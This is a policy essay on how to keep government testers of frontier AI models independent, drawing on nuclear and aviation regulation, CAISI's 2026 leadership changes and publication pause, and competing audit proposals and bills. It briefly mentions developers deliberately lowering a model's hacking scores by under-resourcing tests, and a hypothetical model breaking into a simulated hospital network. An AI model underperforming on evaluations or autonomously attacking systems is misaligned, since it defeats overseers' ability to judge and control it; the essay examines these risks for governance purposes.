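The Davis-Besse nuclear plant was a clearer test in 2001. NRC staff suspected cracks in the reactor's lid and drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year, but let it run until mid-February 2002. Inspectors later found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the lid, leaving only a lining less than half an inch thick. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had delayed the shutdown largely to reduce the cost to the plant's owner. The NRC's chairman disputed this.

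The NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power by then, yet separation had not removed the temptation to protect a company from an expensive decision. But an inspector general could investigate the NRC's decision and publish the result. In 1965, by contrast, the commissioners who decided not to publish the accident study were also responsible for the industry's growth.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

In 1996, Congress removed the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) duty to promote aviation, leaving it responsible only for safety. The FAA was formally separate from the industry when it certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017, but delegating certification work to Boeing weakened its independence.

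The FAA has long let private engineers check some of an aircraft's features on its behalf, because it could never employ enough specialists to check everything. From 2009, a unit of Boeing's own employees did this work for Boeing aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team of international regulators, counted about 1,500 people in the unit and about 45 in the FAA office that oversaw it. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA first delegated 28 of the 87 plans for checking the 737 MAX, and eventually 79 of 91.

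The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail's stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of 0.6. FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the staff who set pilot training told the inspector general that they hadn't known about it.

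In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. That December, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet would have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying with new instructions for pilots while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 a second crash, in Ethiopia, killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after most other countries had.

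Investigators found problems at both the FAA and Boeing. The international team concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's plans for checking it. A House committee's 2020 report describes a Boeing simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS switched on unexpectedly, a delay Boeing considered potentially catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who answered said they had experienced undue pressure.

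The committee also found cases in which FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists, including a dispute over protecting the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion in a settlement over the deception. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots of fraud.

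Few cases meet Carpenter and Moss's standard as well as this one. The public clearly had an interest in a safe flight-control system, and there is evidence of what Boeing wanted and did. However, a better-informed FAA might still have approved the aircraft, since even a regulator with full access can misjudge a design.

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in December 2020. The FAA now approves the company employees who act on its behalf and assigns them FAA advisers, and the law forbids the company to interfere with their work. In February 2024 a group of experts found that Boeing's new arrangements had reduced the opportunities for interference but that managers could still retaliate against these employees. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Investigators mainly blamed Boeing's factory procedures, but they listed ineffective FAA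 oversight as a contributing cause.

Anthropic's promise to have its staff work alongside government testers could create a mild version of the same problem. The engineers who know a model best can save testers weeks of work, but Anthropic decides whether those engineers get promoted. The risk is small if they only explain how the model works, and grows if they start deciding which results count.

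### Do job moves change what evaluators find?

Several prominent government evaluators used to work for AI developers. Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety at the US center, once led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also came from OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving joined the institute after working at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, moved the other way and joined Anthropic in 2025.

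Nobody has measured how staff moves between government evaluators and AI developers affect evaluations, and there are too few moves for a statistical study. Research on other agencies has found effects in both directions. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann's *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them and to other likely employers. But *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015) found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined law firms defending clients against the agency had generally pursued their cases more aggressively, which shows future employers their skill.

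AI evaluators may resemble either group. A tester who finds a serious flaw that a company missed has shown the company a useful skill, as the lawyers did. A tester who has to judge whether a model is too dangerous is more like the patent examiners.

A ban on hiring from developers would leave government evaluators with few candidates who have trained a frontier model. Cooling-off periods and rules that keep staff from working on their former employer's models would restrict hiring less. But they would do little to correct assumptions that staff from different developers share. For example, people from OpenAI and Anthropic may make the same mistake about a Google model.

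### Three leaders in four months

A director of the US center apparently lost his job over a tie to a developer. In April 2026 the government chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead the center, then still called CAISI. The White House removed him four days after he started. Transformer reports that people attributed the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time.

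The concern about Burns was reasonable, because the center tests models from Anthropic, his former employer, and from its rivals. But the government must have known he had worked there when it chose him, and it could have barred him from decisions about Anthropic. Firing him also showed his successors how quickly they could lose the job.

Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, took over in late April (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*). He resigned on July 20. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary (*Scoop*, 2026). In an August letter to the commerce secretary, Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote that Fall had resigned but later in the letter cited reports that the White House had ousted him. The evidence that Burns was fired is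 much stronger than the evidence that Fall was pressured to leave.

Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST only three weeks earlier, then also became the center's acting director. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the center still didn't have one in early November, according to ABC News.

### Which reports stopped?

On June 9, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out Executive Order 14409. The order gave the NSA a leading role in frontier testing. The stated concern was that people could misuse advanced models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The center was to continue testing models and sharing its results within the government.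 Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story.

The story relied on unnamed sources. In its only recorded comment, the White House said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, without confirming or denying the order.

By November, the Associated Press was reporting that the center had "stopped publishing its research", in a story carried by ABC News. But NIST's website lists several publications by the center after the reported order:

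| Date in 2026 | Publication |
|---|---|
| July 17 | Assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 |
| July 23 | Joint assessment with UK AISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3 |
| After August 14 | Notice about the Chinese model GLM-5.3 |
| October 16 | Advice on handling incidents with AI agents |
| November 24 | Draft guidance on measuring how much AI adds to people's abilities |

The center therefore still publishes general guidance and at least some results on Chinese models. It wrote the October advice with two security agencies. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends that organizations notify the government and share information with the public when their agents misbehave. The November draft is open for comment until February 22, 2027, according to NIST.

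Two kinds of results are missing. The first is separate assessments of American models. NIST lists none after June, but it also lists none in the previous year and a half. The last was the joint report on OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. The order may have stopped reports that the center was planning, or it may have made an existing practice official. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing the order or the center's publication plans.

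The missing results also include tests for Chinese propaganda and censorship. In 2025 the center found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did. Khanna complained that the center no longer published such results, although the administration's own AI Action Plan had told it to do so "as appropriate". CAISI's GLM-5.2 report supports this complaint, since its stated aims cover the model's capabilities, security and safeguards but not censorship. Fear of hackers is a less convincing reason for leaving out these results, because knowing how a model answers questions about Taiwan wouldn't help anyone break into a computer.

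Security is a better reason for withholding some results on American models, especially unreleased ones. But the center published Kimi K3's hacking scores four days before the model was due to be available for download. If that was safe, a similar summary for a released American model, whose developer can still block dangerous requests, would probably be safe too. In the text of the Kimi K3 assessment, UK AISI and CAISI gave hacking scores for leading American models but did not name the models.

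Both Republicans and Democrats objected to the pause. In late June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. In the letter, released as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he supported the NSA's new role but asked them to let the center publish "to the extent possible". He argued that its findings help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models and help other researchers build better tests. The reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out within a month, though there is no evidence that his letter was the reason.

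In August, most of the questions came from Democrats. Senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand asked the White House to explain its policy on limiting access to advanced models, according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026). Khanna asked the Commerce Department to justify the removal of the directors and the block on reports, and to explain why the center had taken down documents about its testing agreements with developers. Transformer reports that in May the department removed without explanation a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

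### Closer to the White House

In October 2026 the center, by then renamed CAISSI, moved closer to the White House, though it formally remained part of NIST. Reuters relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the center. In November two former officials gave the Associated Press a slightly different account, saying that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

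A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said that the center's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. The Anthropic episode in June supports this argument. According to Transformer, the center apparently tested Fable 5 days before the government restricted it, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But the results seem to have had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among the president's advisers. An evaluator can be fully independent and still achieve nothing if it has no access to the people making the decisions.

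Britain also offers some evidence that an evaluator can be close to a head of government without being silenced. Leung advises the prime minister on AI while serving as UK AISI's technology chief, and the institute still publishes findings that embarrass developers.

The White House might also help the center get more money. The center's regular budget is only $10 million a year, though Transformer reports that its funding this year is about $15 million because it also gets half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. In the earlier example, searching one model for one kind of rare failure would cost $600,000, or 6 percent of the regular budget.

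Depending on the White House for extra money could also make the center more cautious. Cairncross, who reportedly helped order the pause in publication, would now supervise the people who write the reports. The White House wants American AI companies to stay ahead of China's, and it may also have to decide whether to restrict their models. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar combination of jobs, but it could license reactors, while CAISI can't stop a company from releasing a model.

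CAISI has little protection if its superiors dislike its findings. Congress hasn't written its duties into law, so officials can change its leaders, reporting line and publications without congressional approval. DOT&E's director can at least send Congress a report that the defense secretary may not edit.

### The framework nobody can read

The voluntary testing framework that the administration finished in August 2026 was still secret in September, according to CBS News. In October, two Democratic senators asked how much the AI industry had influenced it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

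The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. Cairncross's office later declined to produce key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The government has good reason to keep parts of such a framework secret, because developers who knew the questions in its hacking test could train their models to do worse on them and stay below the threshold for extra scrutiny. But NIST keeps its face recognition test photographs secret while publishing its rules, scoring formulas and results. The government could likewise classify the hacking test and still publish how long a review lasts, who can see the results and how a company can appeal. Without those rules, outsiders can't check whether the government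 treats a company it likes the same way as one it is fighting in court.

### Has anyone changed a finding?

In the older cases, investigators had internal documents showing that the Atomic Energy Commission had withheld an accident study and that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists. No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a CAISI test result or ordered its staff to call a dangerous model safe. The best-supported claim is that officials restricted what the center could publish, and even that rests on anonymous sources and the pattern of what it has published since.

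Restricting publication is still interference. Suppose the center tests ten American models and finds serious problems in two. If it publishes nothing, customers will treat all ten alike, even though the tests were honest and the results correct. Withholding results from the public is less harmful than falsifying them, because the other agencies that receive the results can still act on them.

What is known about the center in 2026 points more to control by political officials than to capture by industry. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) criticizes the administration's "susceptibility to outside interests", but that describes a weakness, and Carpenter and Moss would ask for proof that a company had exploited it. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI publicly called for a stronger center only days before the reported pause, though a company's private position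 can differ from its public one.

Such officials can now also influence other agencies more easily. According to Graham (2026), in *EPA’s research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says*, the Environmental Protection Agency replaced its independent research office with a unit inside the office of the agency's head, and an official has said the administration's priorities now sway its research.

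Officials at the Commerce Department, which includes NIST and the Census Bureau, deleted a ban on political interference from the department's scientific integrity policy after the bureau issued a report tied to a think tank aligned with Trump (Wang, 2026, *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report*). The article isn't about CAISI, but the center's staff could no longer cite that ban to refuse an official's request to soften a finding.

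## How could development and evaluation of frontier models be separated?

The US center that tests frontier models has no statute protecting it from its superiors. Congress could write one based on the law behind DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office. But DOT&E works for the buyer of the systems it tests, and a frontier evaluator usually doesn't, so a copy of that law would lack much of what makes the original effective.

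### Where the comparison with weapons fails

A missile contractor that wants a production order has much the same conflict of interest as an AI company that wants to launch a model, and each knows far more about its system than anyone checking it. The Defense Department's operational testing office, DOT&E, has the right to see any departmental record it considers necessary and a duty to send Congress a report that its superiors can't edit. Both the right and the duty would be just as useful to an AI evaluator.

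With frontier models, the government has no equivalent of the Pentagon's power to withhold production money, because a developer has millions of other customers and may refuse a test. Refusing has become riskier, though. Conner calls the Trump administration's unpublished testing framework a "de facto" licensing system, and in June export controls led Anthropic to shut off two models. But officials can apply this pressure to one company and not another. For a more predictable substitute for the Pentagon's leverage as a buyer, Congress would have to require a license or let an agency stop a release.

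DOT&E also relies on the military services to run the tests. No comparable organizations exist for frontier models, so an office that only reviewed tests run by others would mostly be reviewing the developer's own tests.

Weapons developers and AI developers also have different incentives around test scores. A weapon has to score well to pass, so DOT&E watches for tests that are too easy. An AI developer would want a low score for hacking if a high one could delay a launch, and it could easily produce a low score by giving the model too little time or poor tools.

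Finally, AI companies keep changing their products. Suppose five developers each make one important update a month, and testing an update takes a team two weeks. The 60 updates would take 120 team-weeks a year, so the government would need at least three full-time teams. It could save work by testing only major changes, but someone would have to decide which changes are major, and the developer will usually know that before the government does.

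### A statutory testing office

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a testing program in September 2025. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a summary in a database of AI legislation, describes a program in the Energy Department that would offer standardized and classified tests of how likely AI systems are to cause incidents. The department would have 90 days to set it up. The department already runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so it has secure buildings and staff who are used to working in secret.

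In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, MIRI, a research institute that fears superintelligent AI, welcomes the bill but points out that companies could train a model or use it internally without first telling the government. An office therefore might not know there was a model to test.

Congress could also build on the existing center. In June 2026, the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the center into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That would make the center harder to abolish, but the center would still need a separate legal right to access unreleased models.

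### Research centers as assessors

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) proposes using FFRDCs, the nonprofit-run centers that work mainly for government. It objects that the NSA both sets and applies the threshold in Executive Order 14409, with no outside experts to catch its mistakes. Under the proposal, the Defense Department would name qualified centers to do the assessments, and cleared federal agencies would keep the final decision.

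The proposal names four candidates, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute (which helped grade IARPA's trojan detectors), and part of the Institute for Defense Analyses. Rules on outside work keep these centers from depending on AI developers for money. They already have secure facilities and technical staff, so using them would ease the shortage of experts and reduce the risk of leaks sooner than building a new office would. An extra assessor would add time and expense, but the proposal describes both as manageable because the centers are already under contract.

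The centers are less independent of the government. The proposal counts their existing relationships with the agencies that run the benchmark as an advantage, but those relationships also mean that the centers would be checking their own customers' work. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors. After the Institute for Defense Analyses abruptly lost its work for DOT&E in 2025, a center might hesitate to contradict the NSA. A civilian agency could instead sponsor the assessments under a multiyear contract. Even then, a center would see only the models that developers chose to submit, because the order is voluntary.

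### A clearinghouse for private evaluators

Less than two weeks earlier, in late September, the Federation of American Scientists had also published a different plan, for auditing companies' own safety claims. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit private auditors and assign them to audits. Companies that opted in would fund the system through fees. The plan resembles the Gujarat experiment, in which auditors reported far more honestly once the firms they audited no longer chose and paid them.

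The plan relies on private auditors partly out of concern that two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, will weaken independent federal agencies. *Loper Bright* ended courts' deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the President's power to remove the heads of independent agencies. The concern is reasonable for a statutory office, but the clearinghouse would also be under government oversight, and a President who controlled it could influence which auditors got accredited.

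A larger weakness is that companies could stay out. Plants in Gujarat had to submit an audit, but an AI company that expected a bad report could decline to join, or could join and later quit. If five developers each paid $20 million and one quit after a critical audit, the clearinghouse would lose a fifth of its income. The clearinghouse would then have a reason to please developers, the same incentive the plan was supposed to remove from auditors. Compulsory fees would solve this.

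Assigning auditors also works less well with so few clients. A firm that audits one of five developers this year can expect to audit the others soon, and may hope to sell them security advice in the meantime. The clearinghouse would have to restrict such sales. It would also need a check like Gujarat's unannounced repeat readings, perhaps a second firm redoing some of the tests.

### Licensed private auditors

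Other plans would require audits but leave more of the work to a private market. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* proposes requiring a government license for every frontier model, based on audits by approved private firms. A neutral technical agency would set the standards. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, argues in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that the technology changes too fast for fixed rules and that competing verifiers, accountable for real-world results, would keep up better.

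Competition could also reward leniency, as it did among credit rating agencies. If developers choose among licensed verifiers, a strict firm may lose business long before a disaster shows it was right to be strict. Holding verifiers accountable for results is a weak check on leniency when those results are rare catastrophes.

A market also takes time to build. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that one such framework assumes a new private industry of assessors. It suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier companies to cover. That seems right for the next few years. The case for a private market would be stronger if dozens of companies trained frontier models.

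Some states have moved ahead of Congress. Brookings reports that Illinois has enacted the first mandatory annual third-party audits for large AI models. The Massachusetts Senate passed a provision in July that would require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The House version does not include it, and the two chambers have until January 5, 2027 to agree, according to Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*.

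A clean audit can reassure people about risks it didn't cover. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, defines catastrophic risk partly by the harm from a single incident. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. If criminals used a model for a thousand separate thefts of $10 million each, they would steal $10 billion without any one theft reaching the threshold. An auditor could correctly report that the model's developer was managing catastrophic risk well, and customers might take that to mean the model was safe.

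Whoever licenses auditors can also misuse that power. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which fear of AI catastrophe is common. The concern has some merit, since evaluators who expect disaster may read an ambiguous result as alarming. But an official could use the same argument to exclude evaluators who had embarrassed a favored company. Published licensing criteria and a right of appeal would make that harder.

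### Government evaluators inside companies

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) goes furthest on access. It would place teams of federal examiners in the companies that build the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models. They would review safeguards during development but stay out of business decisions and content moderation. The paper compares these examiners to bank and nuclear examiners, and to the Pentagon staff who work in weapons factories. The factory comparison is limited because the Pentagon has access as a customer, while AI examiners would need a law to give them access.

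Examiners on site could see problems long before a model launches, and its weights would never have to leave the building. But ten examiners at each of five companies would cost $20 million a year, twice CAISI's regular budget, assuming $400,000 each for pay and support. The companies could also offer the best examiners several times their government salaries.

People who work in a company's offices for years may come to see its problems as the company does. The evidence from nuclear regulation is mixed. At the Davis-Besse plant, the regulator's staff suspected there were cracks, but the agency still delayed the shutdown.

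Moving examiners between companies would help, but they would have to learn new systems each time. If that takes six months, an examiner who moves every two years spends a quarter of each posting learning. A four-year posting would cut that to an eighth but leave more time for friendships to form with the company's staff. It may be better to allow long postings and have a team outside the company repeat some of the tests, without telling the examiners which ones.

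### The designs compared

The entries below describe a typical version of each design. Details of a law or contract could change them.

| Design | Answers to | Who pays | Who staffs it | What it may see | Who controls publication and use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory office | Agency head and Congress | Congress | Government employees | What the statute lets it demand | The office reports, and can stop a release only if the law allows it |
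| FFRDC assessors | The sponsoring agency | Federal government | The center | What developers agree to submit | Federal agencies decide, largely in secret |
| Clearinghouse | A federal body | Developers that opt in, through a common fund | Accredited private firms | What the terms of membership allow | The clearinghouse sets the rules on publication, and developers decide on release |
| Licensed private auditors | The licensing agency, and the developer if it hires them | Usually the developer | Private firms | What the law or contract allows | The agency can use the audit to grant or refuse a license, if one exists |
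| Government evaluators in companies | A federal regulator | Federal government | Government employees | Nearly everything on site | The regulator, within limits on trade secrets |

Only the statutory office and the evaluators inside companies have a legal right to see information a developer would rather hide. They are also the most exposed to political pressure, since the same officials can control the staff, budget and decision.

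### Ten days before a launch

Suppose a company plans to release a model on March 20. On March 10, an evaluator finds that the model broke into a simulated hospital network by itself in six of ten attempts. None of the company's earlier models ever succeeded.

The company says it can have a new filter ready in four days. To be confident that fewer than 1 percent of attacks get past the filter, the evaluator needs about 300 attempts without a success. If each attempt lasts eight hours and the evaluator can run 20 at a time, the check takes five days. It should finish on March 19, with a day to spare.

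On March 17, an attack succeeds after 180 have failed. The company says that one success in 181 attempts is a rate of about 0.6 percent, which is below the limit. The evaluator replies that the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 percent. Both are right about the numbers, so the outcome depends on who decides.

Under the clearinghouse, the evaluator is a private firm whose fee doesn't depend on the result, so it has little reason to soften the finding. It reports the finding to the company and the clearinghouse, but neither it nor the clearinghouse can delay the launch. The company may postpone the launch out of conscience or fear of lawsuits. Otherwise the company releases the model on March 20 with a check unfinished, and the firm can warn the public only in general terms, because the details would help attackers.

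Now suppose the evaluators are government employees in the company's offices and their agency can order a temporary hold. They might well have found the problem in January, when the company's own staff began using the model. If they didn't, the agency can hold the release while the evaluators run about 290 more attempts with the same filter. If none succeeds, they can be confident the success rate is below 1 percent. That takes five more days and moves the launch from March 20 to March 22. If another attack gets through, the delay will be longer.

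A hold can also be a mistake. If models that anyone can download already break into the same network, holding this one back protects few hospitals and denies their security staff a useful tool. Anthropic made a similar argument about the export controls on its Fable 5 model. The agency should have to test released models on the same task before it extends a hold. To guard against political misuse, the law could require that the evaluators write a finding before any hold and that Congress receive it unedited. An official who wanted to punish a company would then need the evaluators' help or have to act openly without it.

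In either system, the ten-day deadline tempts developers to give evaluators the final model late, in the hope that nobody will want to stop a launch that is already scheduled. If testing had to last a fixed number of days from the date of full access, giving access late would delay the developer's own launch.

### The bills before Congress

In early December 2026, Congress had three main bills on frontier AI, and none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

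| Bill | Status | Who would test | Control over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, later revised | Independent verification organizations | The government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sponsor announced its introduction on December 3 | Independent verification organizations | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
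| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release |

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the original FRONTIER Act on July 23. Its requirements, including independent audits, vary with the size of the developer, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and measures a developer's size by its spending on AI over three years. A computing threshold is easy to check, but it would exclude a model trained with slightly fewer operations, however good that model was at hacking.

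OpenAI supports mandatory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the July bill would override state laws immediately, while its private auditing market would take years to set up. The group also objected that developers would still decide whether to release a dangerous model. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors the bill, interprets it in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* as allowing the government to suspend a model's development or deployment. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a developer could still release a dangerous model if officials didn't suspend it in time. Trahan's revision no longer overrides stronger state laws, but Obernolte has not formally joined it.

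The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, reverses the default. When evaluators are late, a licensing system delays a model's release, while a system that only lets officials block models allows the release to go ahead. Licensing is therefore safer when evaluators are understaffed, but it costs developers more and lets officials hurt a company by doing nothing. A deadline for decisions would limit that power, but if approval became automatic at the deadline, an understaffed agency would again let models through untested.

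In September, Schiff had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). The SAFE AI Act comes closer to that than the bill Schiff introduced. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and again before release, which addresses the complaint that tests just before launch come too late. Because the evaluators would be government employees, developers could not choose them. Under the other two bills, that protection depends on who picks and pays the verification organizations, since each developer could still be allowed to hire whichever nominally independent organization it liked best.

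The draft's sponsors are Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. That authority would take effect almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect after 18 months.

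The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. CAISI would then both evaluate models and regulate their developers, whereas DOT&E only reports on weapons and leaves decisions about them to others. Engineers may be less open with an evaluator who could slow their next project.

All three bills put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American business. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar mix of duties, and Congress eventually split it up. A separate agency would avoid the conflict but would take longer to build. A simpler safeguard would be to let the evaluators report directly to Congress, as DOT&E does, whatever the commerce secretary decides about a release.

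A coalition that includes Consumer Reports and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate in September for mandatory independent audits and government-set safety standards. None of the three bills is likely to provide either soon. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills left unfinished.

Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has set a shorter deadline, telling frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026. If developers can choose and pay those auditors, the audits done to meet this first federal deadline will repeat the arrangement that worked so badly in Gujarat.
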